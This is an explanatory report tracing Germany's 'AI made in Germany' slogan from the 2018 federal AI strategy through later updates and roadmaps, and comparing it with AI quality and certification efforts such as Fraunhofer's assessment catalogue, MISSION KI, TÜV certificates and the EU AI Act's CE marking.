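# "AI made in Germany": the brand slogan of Germany's 2018 AI strategy

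## Where did the slogan come from, and what did the 2018 strategy mean by it?

The German Federal Government presented its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) in November of that year under the slogan "AI made in Germany". The ministries for research, economic affairs and labour drew up the strategy and made the slogan the title of its summary. They wanted the slogan to become a mark of quality recognised worldwide, as "Made in Germany" had long been for cars and machine tools.

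The older label, "Made in Germany", began as a British defence against German goods. British manufacturers, including Sheffield's cutlers, had complained about cheap German imitations, and in 1887 Parliament passed the Merchandise Marks Act, which required imports bearing a British-looking name or mark to state their country of origin. The words were therefore at first a warning to buyers. German goods improved over the following decades, and the label became a recommendation. *Germany tries to catch up on AI* (2018), an article published by Germany's international broadcaster DW in the week of the AI strategy, described the three words as a "pretty valuable" seal of approval. The label still recorded only where a product came from, and its reputation rested on buyers' long experience with the products.

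### From the Key Points Paper to the cabinet decision

The government used the slogan four months before the strategy. It appears in the first goal of the German Federal Government's *Eckpunkte der Bundesregierung für eine Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), known in English as the Key Points Paper, an outline of goals and measures that the cabinet adopted on 18 July 2018. For the outline, the ministries drew on the March 2017 recommendations of an expert forum on autonomous systems and on a hearing on 29 May 2018 to which Chancellor Angela Merkel had invited experts.

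The idea of competing on quality also circulated in the governing parties. In a paper from the same month, Merkel's conservative alliance, the CDU/CSU (2018), listed the strengths on which a German AI strategy should build: high quality, an analytical way of working, data security and a strong Mittelstand, the country's many small and medium-sized firms. The alliance added that Germany could set standards in these areas.

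The outline is available in English as the German Federal Government's *Key points for a Federal Government Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), so readers can compare the important wording side by side.

| Subject | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | "Artificial Intelligence (AI) made in Germany" soll zum weltweit anerkannten Gütesiegel werden | "Artificial Intelligence (AI) made in Germany" is to become a globally recognised quality mark |
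| What the slogan stands for | einem besonderen und spezifischen Umgang mit der Technologie | a special and specific approach to technology |
| Who should benefit | zum Wohle und Nutzen von Staat und Gesellschaft | creating benefits for the country and society |

The slogan is in English in both columns. German writers normally abbreviate artificial intelligence as KI, for *Künstliche Intelligenz*, and the Key Points Paper does so almost everywhere else. English suited a slogan intended for customers abroad and echoed the old label. A half-German form, "KI made in Germany", also came into use. According to Stifterverband's *Forschungsgipfel 2019* (2019), Helge Braun, the head of Merkel's chancellery, called for it at a research summit in March 2019, meaning AI that respects European values and the German understanding of the rule of law.

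Some of the German wording is more exact than the translation. A *Gütesiegel* is a seal that tells buyers a product meets a stated standard, so the word implies more than a good reputation. *Umgang* means a way of handling or dealing with something. The German therefore describes how a country behaves towards a technology, whereas "approach to technology" could also refer to a method of engineering. The research minister, Anja Karliczek, expressed a similar idea in July. De.digital (2018), a government website on digital policy, quoted her as wanting the technology "to be used to help people".

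The ministries consulted over the summer and autumn, taking account of 109 written comments and holding six specialist forums, according to de.digital's *Federal government adopts artificial intelligence strategy* (2018). The comments broadly agreed with the July goals, and the sentence about the quality mark went into the final text unchanged. The cabinet adopted the strategy on 15 November. The economics minister, Peter Altmaier, confirmed this the same day in a letter to the president of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's sixteen federal states (German Federal Government, *Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung*, 2018).

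Merkel made the case for the strategy in an interview on 13 November, which the German Federal Government quoted on its news page *AI - a brand for Germany*. She said that Germany and Europe had to lead in AI, and that much of Germany's prosperity depended on it, as did its ability to defend European values, human dignity and privacy.

She was more sober when she spoke to the press after a two-day cabinet meeting. The Gulf Times reported her as saying that Germany could not say it was a world leader in AI, and that the aim was therefore for "Made in Germany" to be a brand in this field "as well". *Germany Commits €3 Billion to AI*, an article from the German research liaison office DWIH New York, dates the remark to 16 November and uses "trademark" instead of "brand". Neither translation matches the official goal's word, *Gütesiegel*, which means a quality mark. A brand is a reputation and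 a trademark is a legal right in a name, while a quality mark needs a standard and somebody to check that products meet it.

### The four places where the strategy uses the slogan

In the 45 pages of the English strategy the slogan occurs four times, and its sense shifts from one place to the next.

The slogan is the title of the summary, but the two pages of text that follow never mention it again. They list the government's plans to build a network of at least twelve research centres, create at least 100 additional professorships, send "AI trainers" to at least 1,000 companies a year, and safeguard the say of works councils when employers introduce AI. Here the slogan is a label for the whole programme and makes no particular claim about German products. The opening sentence states the programme's purpose, which in German is to use the technology "zum Wohle aller" (for the good of all).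 *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Berg, 2018), a slide deck by the president of the digital industry association Bitkom, quotes this line at the start.

The claim about quality comes in the chapter on goals. There the government sets itself three aims and gives them equal rank:

- to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI, and so help safeguard Germany's competitiveness;
- to see that people develop and use AI responsibly and for the good of society;
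- to integrate AI in society in ethical, legal, cultural and institutional terms, through a broad public dialogue and active political measures.

The quality mark appears in paragraph (a) of the strategy's aim of competitiveness, alongside excellent research, the rapid transfer of findings into applications and a modern public administration. Ethical and legal principles have their own paragraphs under the second aim. This placement suggests that the mark was meant to stand for leading technology at least as much as for responsible technology.

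The strategy does not say how a product would qualify as "AI made in Germany" or who would decide. It does plan the kind of work that a real certification mark would need, though those passages do not mention the slogan. The government would examine how to audit AI for use in companies, consider setting up public or private bodies to check algorithmic decisions, and write a roadmap for AI standards with DIN, the German standards institute.

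The chapter on the current situation uses the slogan in a different sense. The government repeats, almost word for word, the July sentence about a special and specific approach to technology that benefits the country and society. This describes a purpose, which is hard to certify because it depends on how software is used, not on how advanced it is. An unremarkable program could meet the description if a hospital put it to good use. The German text of July says the strategy was to make a contribution to an "AI made in Germany", but the English says it is to "help boost" one, as if it already existed.

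The last use of the slogan is promotional. The government promises to fund flagship projects that join several companies or institutions, and to publicise them through road shows with a demonstration centre. The audience would be Mittelstand firms, start-ups and their international partners, and the projects should "help further establish" the slogan. The road shows were also needed in Germany, because most German companies, especially smaller ones, had no experience with AI. Merkel said at a digital summit in Bavaria that most Mittelstand companies were perhaps not as far along as they should be, according to Bangkok Post's *Merkel says German 'Mittelstand' mustn't fall behind in AI race*.

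The strategy's final measure, a communications strategy, is also promotional. It aims to highlight the human-centred approach and the orientation to the common good, publicise support services, explain AI in understandable terms, and improve Germany's image in the field around the world. The slogan does not appear in this measure, although the purpose of a national brand is to improve a country's image abroad. Elsewhere in the strategy, the government gives Germany Trade & Invest, its agency for foreign trade and investment, the task of making German AI providers more visible.

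A few pages before the communications plan, the government reports that civil society groups objected during the consultation to public relations work that served only to win acceptance for AI. They asked for a real part in shaping it. The government offered them dialogue forums and a new fund for projects on technology and society. Even so, the strategy had more definite plans for promotion than for any of the slogan's other meanings in the text.

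The best-known definition of the slogan comes from the German Federal Government's news page, not the strategy. There the government said the slogan should become an international brand, synonymous with "modern, secure AI applications for the common good" that rest on European values. The strategy does include IT security as one of its detailed goals and the common good as its second main aim, and its research chapter calls for AI that is compatible with European values such as data security and citizens' control over their personal data. But it was on the news page that the government tied these elements to the slogan and described it as a brand instead of a quality mark.

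### The money behind the strategy

The government put €500 million for AI into the 2019 federal budget, to cover that year and the following ones, and intended to provide about €3 billion in all up to 2025. It expected this money to draw in at least as much again from business, science and the Länder, bringing the total to €6 billion or more.

The news page gives a different figure. It refers to equivalent private investment and then to "an additional six billion euros", which is inconsistent because matching €3 billion would add only another €3 billion. The strategy's total is the one to use because the cabinet adopted that document. DWIH New York also interpreted the sum as a total of more than €6 billion. The strategy allocates no money to developing or awarding a quality mark.

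### Ethics "made in Europe"

The strategy's chapter on regulation uses the phrase "AI made in Europe" and never "AI made in Germany". In it, the government advocates "ethics by, in and for design", which means attending to ethical questions at every stage, from research and development to the deployment and monitoring of a finished system. It calls this approach the hallmark of an "AI made in Europe" strategy. On the next page, it adds that ethical requirements and the rule of law should guide the whole process and so safeguard the hallmark of "AI made in Europe".

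The strategy does not explain how the two slogans relate, but European law is a likely reason that it attached the German name to competitiveness and the European one to ethics. The most important rules for AI at the time were European. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, had applied since May 2018, and the European Commission was preparing a joint plan for AI with the member states. A purely German promise of ethical AI would have had to rely on European law for much of its content.

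What the government meant by trustworthy AI depends on what it meant by AI. The strategy distinguishes "strong" AI, with intellectual abilities equal to those of humans or greater, from "weak" AI, which solves specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science. The government confined itself to the weak kind and named five fields:

- deduction systems and machine-based proofs;
- knowledge-based systems, which model the expertise of specialists;
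- pattern analysis and recognition, including machine learning;
- robotics;
- interaction between people and machines through language, images and gestures.

To count as "trusted AI", a system must let people see how it reaches its decisions. It should also be predictable and verifiable, resist manipulation, and not discriminate. If a system uses personal data to make a decision about someone, that person should be able to examine the criteria, objectives and logic behind the decision so that they can challenge unfair treatment. The German Federal Government was thinking of systems such as software that screens job applications, and it wanted works councils to have a say in the selection criteria.

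These conditions were demanding, and in 2018 they were partly still research goals. The government acknowledged that many applications were a "black box" and promised to fund work on explaining them. The promise of trustworthiness covered fairness, privacy, security and transparency in software built for limited tasks. It did not cover the problems that a system with human-level abilities across many tasks would raise, such as whether people could keep control of it.

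### The United States and China in the 2018 texts

A national brand usually sets itself apart from competitors, and the July outline partly identified them. The German Federal Government gave the United States and China as examples of countries that already had AI strategies. It conceded that American and Asian companies dominated the linking of user data globally, which gave them an advantage in AI. But it said the contest over data from factories, business processes and products was only just beginning, and that Germany had a favourable start there because of its manufacturing industry, logistics and trained specialists.

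By November most of this had gone. The final strategy says only that "a number of countries" have strategies, and the English text does not mention China. It refers once to the "enormous success of U.S. and Asian global players", to argue that Germany remains an important place for business because of its Mittelstand. Otherwise the United States appears as a partner. The government counts the country among the nations leading the field, along with Canada, Israel and some Asian countries, and wants joint research with them. The strategy also proposes a transatlantic dialogue on human-centred AI at work.

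A few passages come closer to contrasting German AI with AI from elsewhere. The government wants critical hardware and software under German or European control to avoid dependence on third parties, and it warns that researchers and civil society must not come to rely on money from the increasingly powerful companies that lead AI development. But it doesn't attribute either danger to a particular country or present German AI as an improvement on an American or Chinese model, a comparison that became common among the slogan's critics. The government does keep the industrial argument from July, hoping that Germany will become a world leader in AI for Industrie 4.0, the German term for digitally networked manufacturing.

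## How has the government used and changed the slogan since 2018?

The government almost dropped the slogan when it updated its strategy in December 2020. The update uses "AI made in Germany" twice, both times in reference to a planned award, and "AI made in Europe" six times (German Federal Government, 2020). Ministry papers from 2023 and 2026 used the German slogan again, with more emphasis on industrial strength and independence from foreign suppliers.

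### The brand names in the 2020 update

The government prepared the update with seven expert forums and gave priority to fighting the pandemic, protecting the environment and climate, and working with European and international partners. In the summary, it announced that responsible AI oriented to the common good should become a "trademark" of "AI Made in Europe". Two years earlier, it had linked the common good to "AI made in Germany" on its news page, although the strategy itself had already used "AI Made in Europe" in connection with ethics.

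In the German original, the German Federal Government used a different term for each of its brands:

| German | English | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Markenzeichen einer "AI Made in Europe" | trademark of an "AI Made in Europe" | Responsible AI for the common good |
| Dachmarke "AI Made in Europe" | master brand "AI made in Europe" | A European AI network |
| deutscher KI-Preis "KI – Made in Germany" | German "AI - made in Germany" Award | A prize linked to AI competitions |
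| Marke Sustainable AI | Sustainable AI brand | AI that saves energy and resources |

Germans often use *Markenzeichen* for a typical feature, though it can also mean a registered trademark, so "hallmark" would have been a closer translation. A *Dachmarke*, literally a "roof brand", is a name under which a company groups several other brands. The English "master brand" therefore suggests that the government had placed the European slogan above the German one, although it used the term only for a network of AI research and expertise that it wanted to build in Europe, and did not explain how the German slogan related to it. The government did not mention the 2018 goal of a globally recognised quality mark again, but it did not withdraw it either.

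The award appears in the chapter on attracting and keeping AI specialists. The government wanted to make it part of a set of competitions, called AI challenges, that would encourage practical applications and make German work more visible abroad. The main text uses "AI - made in Germany" as the award's name, but the annex of next steps promises an award "for" AI made in Germany, so there the phrase describes the work that would win. Neither passage mentions a jury, criteria, prize money or a date. Unlike a quality mark, an award would have gone to only a few winners.

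With the "Sustainable AI" brand, the government wanted to limit the energy and resources that AI systems use. It planned to develop the requirements in a participatory process, but said it first needed better data on how much energy and material AI consumes. It hoped to bring together German solutions based on "Sustainability by Design" and "Ethics by Design" under this name and share them internationally. Ethics by design had been associated with the European name in 2018, but the new name mentioned neither Germany nor Europe.

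The government described standards, measurement, accreditation, testing and market surveillance as the backbone of the older "Made in Germany" brand. It promised to develop this product quality system further for AI, but did not connect it to the slogan "AI made in Germany".

The government also reported that in June 2020 the governing coalition had raised planned federal spending on AI up to 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion, as part of its economic response to the pandemic. The extra money was mainly for supercomputers, data, research centres and regional networks of researchers and companies. These were meant to lay the basis for a European AI network and for competitive AI "Made in Europe". The government had not yet decided how to divide the additional €2 billion.

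### Possible reasons for the European name

The government explained why it wanted to work more closely with the EU, but not why it changed its slogan. It wrote that national measures "tend not to be sufficient" for developing and shaping AI successfully. It also listed what the European Commission had published since the 2018 strategy: a coordinated plan for AI (December 2018), ethics guidelines from its expert group (April 2019), and a White Paper setting out options for policy and law (February 2020). The government welcomed the White Paper's approach, called for EU-wide principles of trustworthy AI, and expected the Commission to propose an AI law.

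The connection between these events and the slogan is a fairly strong inference. Once the EU was preparing to define trustworthy AI for all its members, a separate German definition would have repeated the European one or competed with it. Germany also held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2020, which would have made a purely national brand awkward.

Another possibility is that there were too few German AI products to advertise. According to a study the government cited, only about 6% of companies used AI. Products and services containing AI earned them almost €60 billion in 2019, about 1% of the turnover of all companies. But the government used these figures to argue for more support for business. A shortage of products also doesn't explain why it kept the German name for an award meant to attract attention abroad.

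### Two names in one cabinet in 2023

A new coalition under Olaf Scholz took office in December 2021. Its research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, preferred the European version of the slogan. In her foreword to the *Aktionsplan Künstliche Intelligenz* (AI action plan), which her ministry (BMBF) published in late 2023, she named trustworthy AI "Made in Europe" as the goal. She linked this goal to technological sovereignty, by which she meant being able to develop and use AI systems according to one's own ideas. The plan set new priorities for the ministry's part of the existing AI strategy, and she made clear that it was not a new strategy.

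The ministry also used the German name, but less confidently than the government had in 2018. It asked what the unique selling point of an AI "Made in Germany", or "Made in Europe", could be. In its 2018 strategy, the government had assumed there was an answer and described a special and specific approach to technology.

BMBF first ruled out copying the United States or China. Germany did not want to leave the field to a few technology companies, it argued, and did not want state surveillance driven by AI. The government had avoided this contrast in the 2018 strategy. The ministry then named areas where Germany had strengths or opportunities:

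- digitally networked manufacturing;
- biotechnology, energy and environmental technology;
- AI for business customers;
- open-source development.

These are mostly industrial strengths, although rejecting surveillance is a statement of values. In the plan, values are also a product feature. The ministry wanted to turn German research on IT security, including data protection and the right to privacy, into secure AI and AI-based security products "Made in Germany".

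The ministry wrote that AI was far too rarely "Made in Germany" or "Made in Europe", using the phrases only to describe where AI comes from. It cited an international count in which two of the 36 most significant machine-learning systems released in 2022 came from Germany. Private investment in German AI that year was $2.35 billion, about a twentieth of the American figure.

The ministry saw turning research into commercial products as Germany's main weakness in AI. Apart from a few companies, such as the translation service DeepL, the country had had little commercial success with AI that attracted attention. The ministry still counted Germany among the world leaders in AI research, and its own AI budget had risen from €17.4 million in 2017 to a planned €427.2 million in 2023.

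The digital minister, Volker Wissing, served in the same cabinet as Stark-Watzinger and belonged to the same party, the liberal FDP. But in 2023 he used the German name instead of hers, for an initiative to promote AI innovation "Made in Germany".

### Market share in the 2026 roadmap

Friedrich Merz's coalition, in office since May 2025, made AI one of the key technologies in its Hightech Agenda Deutschland, an innovation programme that it advertises with the words "Zukunft made in Germany" (future made in Germany). In May 2026, the research ministry published the programme's plans for AI in the *Künstliche Intelligenz Technologie-Roadmap*. The ministry did not mention the 2018 strategy in the roadmap or present the roadmap as its successor. The roadmap's measures do not include the award planned in 2020.

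One of the roadmap's dated milestones contains the slogan. The ministry wants Germany to be a lead market for industrial AI and AI-based robotics by 2030, thereby putting AI "Made in Germany" into practice and achieving a substantial market share. It plans to turn leading research in robotics and machine learning directly into standard industrial products, and to fund work ranging from robotics laboratories to multipurpose robots. It would judge success by the market share in industrial AI and by the number and market share of German robotics companies.

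The roadmap attached a measurable quantity to the slogan, which the 2018 strategy and the 2020 update had not done. But the ministry did not say how large a share would count as substantial, or of which market, and it described its indicators as starting points or first examples. Customers in a lead market adopt a technology early, but the products they use can be foreign. The ministry's call elsewhere in the roadmap for Germany to become a leading supplier of industrial AI therefore fits the slogan better.

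Other goals in the roadmap have figures, though the ministry does not use the slogan for them:

- 4,000 AI start-ups by 2030, four times as many as in 2025;
- AI in the core processes of more than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers by 2029;
- 10% of Germany's economic output based on AI by 2030.

The ministry also wants many more AI products from Germany by 2030. It hopes they will offer alternatives to products from outside Europe and so strengthen German and European sovereignty.

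The ministry brings up values in a later chapter on the roadmap's general aims, where it promotes AI "Made in Germany" and "Made in Europe" together. It wants to develop European alternatives to the leading AI systems and give Germany and Europe a clear unique selling point as suppliers. It also wants AI under either name to comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, and to be trustworthy, safe, transparent, human-centred and sustainable, which it presents as the Act's values.

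This only partly answers the question the research ministry asked in 2023. The AI Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so compliance cannot by itself distinguish a German product there. Compliance might count for more with customers outside the EU. The government was also negotiating changes to the law. According to Hightech Agenda Deutschland, it wanted "ambitious" adjustments to support competitiveness without lowering the level of protection.

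The Länder have their own brands. The regional programmes in the roadmap include BAIOSPHERE in Bavaria, hessian.AI in Hesse, KI.NRW in North Rhine-Westphalia and Robot Valley Saxony, whose names all refer to their regions. None of the regional programmes the ministry lists has "made in Germany" in its name, although many support the same research, start-ups and industrial uses as the federal programme.

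### Soofi S and digital sovereignty

In September 2026, deutschland.de, a state-backed website that presents Germany to readers abroad, used the slogan as the headline of an article about a particular product. *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) describes Soofi S, a German language model of the kind that powers chatbots. The words "Digital sovereignty" appear above the headline.

Six research institutes and two start-ups are developing the Soofi model. Training began in March 2026 at a Deutsche Telekom computing centre in Munich, where up to 1,024 graphics processors processed 27 trillion tokens (small pieces of text and code). The developers optimised the model for German and announced it in mid-June. It did better than similar models in tests on German-language tasks.

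Jörg Bienert of the Center of Sovereign AI, which is involved in the project, told Ermisch that Germany was becoming economically and politically dependent on foreign models. He pointed to an American decision in mid-June that cut off companies outside the United States overnight from Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model from the American company Anthropic. He thought European companies, authorities and operators of critical infrastructure had to take this risk seriously.

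Soofi S reduces this risk because its weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training, are public. A company can download them and run the model on its own computers, which keeps its data in-house. No provider can then withdraw the model or raise its price. The article acknowledges that the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek also offer models with public weights, so a model doesn't have to be German to provide these benefits.

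The clearer difference is in the training data. The Soofi developers publish their data and methods, whereas users of DeepSeek cannot know what its makers may have censored. This connects "made in Germany" to transparency, though not quite the kind the government asked of trusted AI in 2018, because publishing the training data lets outsiders examine what went into a model but does not by itself explain a particular answer.

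A headline on a state-backed website is weaker evidence of policy than a strategy adopted by the cabinet, but this one is consistent with the roadmap of four months earlier, where the research ministry also presented German AI as an alternative to foreign systems.

### Has the meaning moved from values to industry?

The slogan already had an industrial meaning in 2018, when the strategy placed the quality mark under competitiveness. The 2026 milestone makes that industrial purpose more explicit.

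The government also still refers to values, but in 2020 it attached them to the European name, and by 2026 the research ministry was taking them from an EU law. The ministry's list does not include the common good, although "human-centred" partly overlaps with it.

The clearest addition to the slogan's meaning is independence, which was a goal of the 2018 strategy for critical hardware and software but not part of the slogan. The research ministry linked independence and the slogan more closely in 2023, and in 2026 the ministry and deutschland.de both used the German name while arguing for alternatives to foreign systems. The government does not announce a new meaning in any of these texts, and different people wrote them for different purposes, so they are evidence of a trend rather than a decision.

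After this change, a buyer checking the promise of independence would have to look more at who controls the model, the data and the computers than at whether the product meets a standard. That control depends partly on where they come from.

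## Did it become a recognised quality mark?

"AI made in Germany" did not become the recognised quality mark that the government had announced in 2018. A quality mark needs published criteria, a test of whether a product meets them, a body that awards the mark, and buyers who know what it means. In its strategy papers, the government set no criteria for the slogan and named no organisation to award it.

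Some German industrial marks do meet these conditions. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, tests electrical products against safety standards and lets manufacturers print its mark on those that pass. The mark is more than 100 years old, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). Since 2020 VDE and several other organisations have tried to develop criteria and tests for a similar AI mark. They have made more progress on the criteria and tests than on a national label.

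### The standards roadmap and the Fraunhofer catalogue

The roadmap for AI standards that the government had promised in 2018 appeared in November 2020. DIN and DKE, the standards body for electrical engineering, wrote it with about 300 experts, and a second edition followed in 2022. The roadmap identified where standards were missing and recommended a national programme, "Trusted AI", to develop ways of testing and certifying AI systems, but it is not a standard.

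Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute near Bonn, came closer to a usable test with its AI assessment catalogue, published in German in 2021 and in English in 2023. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) argued that existing guidelines often stated their requirements abstractly, and that these now had to be made concrete. The catalogue is for developers who want to build trustworthy systems and auditors who examine them. Its foreword uses the phrase "made in Germany" to describe AI standardisation.

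The catalogue covers six dimensions of trustworthiness: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, an assessor decides how much protection the application needs, analyses the risks and sets objectives. The assessor then checks what the developer has done about the training data, the AI component, the software around it and the system's operation. Under reliability, for example, the catalogue has separate checks for normal conditions and for disturbed input, such as image noise that stops a self-driving car from detecting a pedestrian. The criteria also vary with the application, so software that sorts job applications needs different ones from a camera system that inspects car bodies.

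The catalogue supplied criteria and a method, but no quality mark. Fraunhofer completed it before the EU had finished the AI Act, so the catalogue alone cannot prove compliance with the Act, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out.

Fraunhofer developed the catalogue further in a project called ZERTIFIZIERTE KI (certified AI), with three universities, DIN and the federal cybersecurity office. The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia (NRW), which started the certification effort, hoped it would help establish "KI Made in Germany" as a quality brand. When the project closed on 7 December 2026, the partners presented a new edition of the catalogue that refers extensively to the AI Act, along with a testing platform and prototype tools that they had tried out with companies. They described these results as the basis for future testing laboratories. Fraunhofer IAIS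 titled its announcement *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026), naming the state instead of the country.

Readers have downloaded the catalogue more than 7,000 times since 2021. That shows interest among specialists, but not that anyone used the catalogue to assess a product.

### MISSION KI and the promised label

The federal government came closest to turning the slogan into a quality mark with MISSION KI, an initiative that digital minister Volker Wissing promoted in 2023. The announcement, acatech's *Mission KI* (2023), contains the phrase "AI Made in Germany" and a promise of a voluntary German *Gütesiegel* for AI, the word the government had used for its goal in 2018. acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, ran the initiative with €32 million of federal money, which also had to cover work on data sharing, support for start-ups, and AI centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern.

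Six organisations were to develop the standards behind the label:

- AI Quality & Testing Hub;
- CertifAI;
- Fraunhofer IAIS;
- the German branch of the consultancy PwC;
- TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to Germany's technical inspection companies;
- VDE.

Their task was to develop and try out quality and testing standards, and acatech said that the initiative would then "define" a label. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Wichtiger Schritt für gemeinsame KI-Prüfkriterien in Deutschland* (2023) used stronger wording, saying that the partners were to "establish" one. Establishing a label takes more than defining it in a document, because somebody must also award it and companies must want it.

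The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, DFKI, tested the methods in medicine and healthcare. DFKI's *TrustifAI* lists five fields:

- detecting skin cancer in images;
- identifying risks before doctors insert a breathing tube for an operation;
- supporting decisions about tumour treatment;
- forecasting demand for ambulances;
- training psychotherapists.

DFKI was developing criteria and tests particularly for high-risk applications, but the finished standard is for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. Software that detects skin cancer would probably count as high-risk, since the Act's category includes many medical devices. The pilots may have improved the methods, but some involved products the standard was not intended for.

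In Berlin on 26 November 2025, the partners presented the voluntary quality standard and digital testing portal they had produced. A company that completes the procedure gets a test report, which it can show to customers, investors or public authorities that buy software. VDE did not mention a label in its announcement and no longer named CertifAI as a partner.

VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a later service in which VDE guides companies through the assessment. This service also ends with a report. The initiative ended in December 2025, apparently without issuing the label that acatech had promised. Companies can still use the standard, and another organisation could build a label on it.

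### How an assessment works

The most detailed public account of the procedure is *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. It includes a short example that covers an AI system for optimising electricity distribution but stops before the grading, so the indicators and grades below are hypothetical.

The company first describes what the system is for, its main components, its connections to other systems and the conditions in which it operates. It then analyses how much protection is necessary in each of the standard's six dimensions:

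| Dimension | Relevance to the electricity system |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Always part of the assessment, whatever the product |
| Transparency | Central, because operators and regulators must be able to check why the system distributed power as it did |
| Non-discrimination | Minor, because the decisions depend on technical parameters |
| Human oversight and control | Depends on the use case |
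| Data quality, protection and governance | Depends on the use case |
| AI-specific cybersecurity | Depends on the use case |

The standard then turns each dimension into something an assessor can check, using four levels called values, criteria, indicators and observables. For example, transparency is a value, and one of its criteria is traceability and documentation. An indicator for this criterion might be whether the system records its decisions. The observable might be a log from which an engineer can reconstruct why the system cut the supply to a substation on a particular day.

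The assessor grades each observable from A (the strongest fulfilment) to D (requirement not met) and combines these into a grade for each criterion. A criterion with a high need for protection must reach an A. If the company had rated the need for traceability as high and the logs received only a B, the system would fail, even with an A for everything else.

The OECD entry describes the assessment as a plausibility check, so a pass indicates only that the company's measures seem appropriate to the needs it identified. The standard does not quantify the remaining risk, so a grid operator could not learn from a pass how often the system makes mistakes. An outside check is optional, and the company can assess itself instead. This keeps the procedure affordable for start-ups, but buyers would probably trust a self-assessment less.

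The result applies only to the version the company assessed. It becomes invalid if the system's purpose changes, the company modifies the system significantly, or outside conditions shift, for example because thousands of households install heat pumps and use electricity at different times.

The OECD entry listed no use cases from companies that had applied the standard. This is weak evidence about how widely companies use it, because the OECD relies on users to submit use cases.

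The testing itself can be hard, as work on a real product shows. In a project separate from MISSION KI, TÜV AI.Lab helped assess software that recommends candidates on the recruiting platform Stepstone. CORDIS's *AI risk tests expose hidden flaws in generative AI* explains that average results for a group can look acceptable even when some of its members are treated unfairly. A recommender might treat women and older applicants fairly overall but rank older women too low. Detecting this takes test data with enough people in each combination of characteristics, which a small company may not have.

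### The AI Act and the CE marking

A German label would have had to coexist with the CE marking, which manufacturers must put on many products before selling them in the EU. The AI Act extends this duty to high-risk AI systems. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), which analyses the draft law, explains that to use the marking, providers must set up a quality management system, write technical documentation, keep logs and put the system through a conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the Act's requirements.

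| | MISSION KI standard | CE marking under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those below the high-risk threshold | High-risk systems |
| Legal status | Voluntary | Compulsory for sale in the EU |
| Who checks | The company, with an outside check if it wants one | The provider or, for some systems, an independent body |
| Result | A test report | Permission to sell the system in the EU |
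| After a major change | The result becomes invalid | The provider must repeat the assessment |

The standard and the marking therefore apply to different products. The Act imposes only transparency duties on limited-risk systems, as VDE noted, which leaves room for a voluntary label. The CE marking does not indicate German origin, because foreign providers need it too. A MISSION KI label would not have guaranteed German origin either, because none of the six dimensions concerns where a company developed its product.

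The Act's timetable has been uncertain. When the EU adopted the law in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery from August 2027. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The inspection companies lobbied on the package and on the negotiations between the EU institutions, according to TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register. They wanted legal certainty and workable procedures for approving the bodies that will carry out independent assessments.

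Some of the technical standards for the Act were also unfinished. In February 2026 DIN (2026) published a draft European standard for the quality management systems that the Act requires. A company can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers how an organisation works and does not show that a particular product complies with the Act.

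### Marks from the inspection companies

The national label did not appear, but the TÜV companies developed marks under their own name, which Germans know from compulsory car inspections. TÜV SÜD has a test mark for low-risk AI. Its first areas of application include autonomous vehicles that carry goods inside factories and warehouses, and software that reduces the energy wasted by automatic sliding doors. The tests depend on the application and can cover energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety.

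TÜV Saarland Solutions, a smaller company in the group, has published the requirements for its own certificate. *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) requires a provider to monitor the system in operation, log relevant events and describe its development process, among other things.

The TÜV companies presented their first joint certification programme for AI in November 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. It starts in 2027 and offers three certificates, which Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes:

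- AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety in systems outside the high-risk category.
- AI Risk Coverage examines the risks of a particular use and how the provider limits them, with documents and visits to the site.
- AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties, such as how the system copes with unexpected input.

A software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a project called CoPilot Pflege took part in the programme's pilot phase. The programme has criteria, tests and organisations to award the certificates, which "AI made in Germany" never had. But its name refers to the inspectors, and the certificates show buyers who tested a system, not which country it came from.

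### What buyers know and what they use

Some evidence suggests that Germans want marks of this kind. In a representative survey of 1,009 people aged 16 and over by the polling company Forsa, 73% said that voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies were important. Hesse reports that 55% trusted independent testing organisations most to carry out safety tests, while only 6% most trusted the manufacturers. The study came from the TÜV companies' association, whose members sell such tests. The figures also concern independence rather than nationality, so they don't show that people would prefer a German product to a foreign one with the same certificate.

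Business customers mostly use American products. The industry association Bitkom surveyed 603 companies with at least 20 employees by telephone in July and August 2026, and asked those that use AI which applications they use. manage it's *KI aus China?* gives the results:

| Application | Country of provider | Share of AI-using companies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | United States | 76% |
| Microsoft Copilot | United States | 35% |
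| Google Gemini | United States | 28% |
| Meta's Llama | United States | 8% |
| SAP's AI functions, including Joule | Germany | 6% |
| Claude | United States | 3% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2% |
| Alibaba's Qwen | China | 1% |

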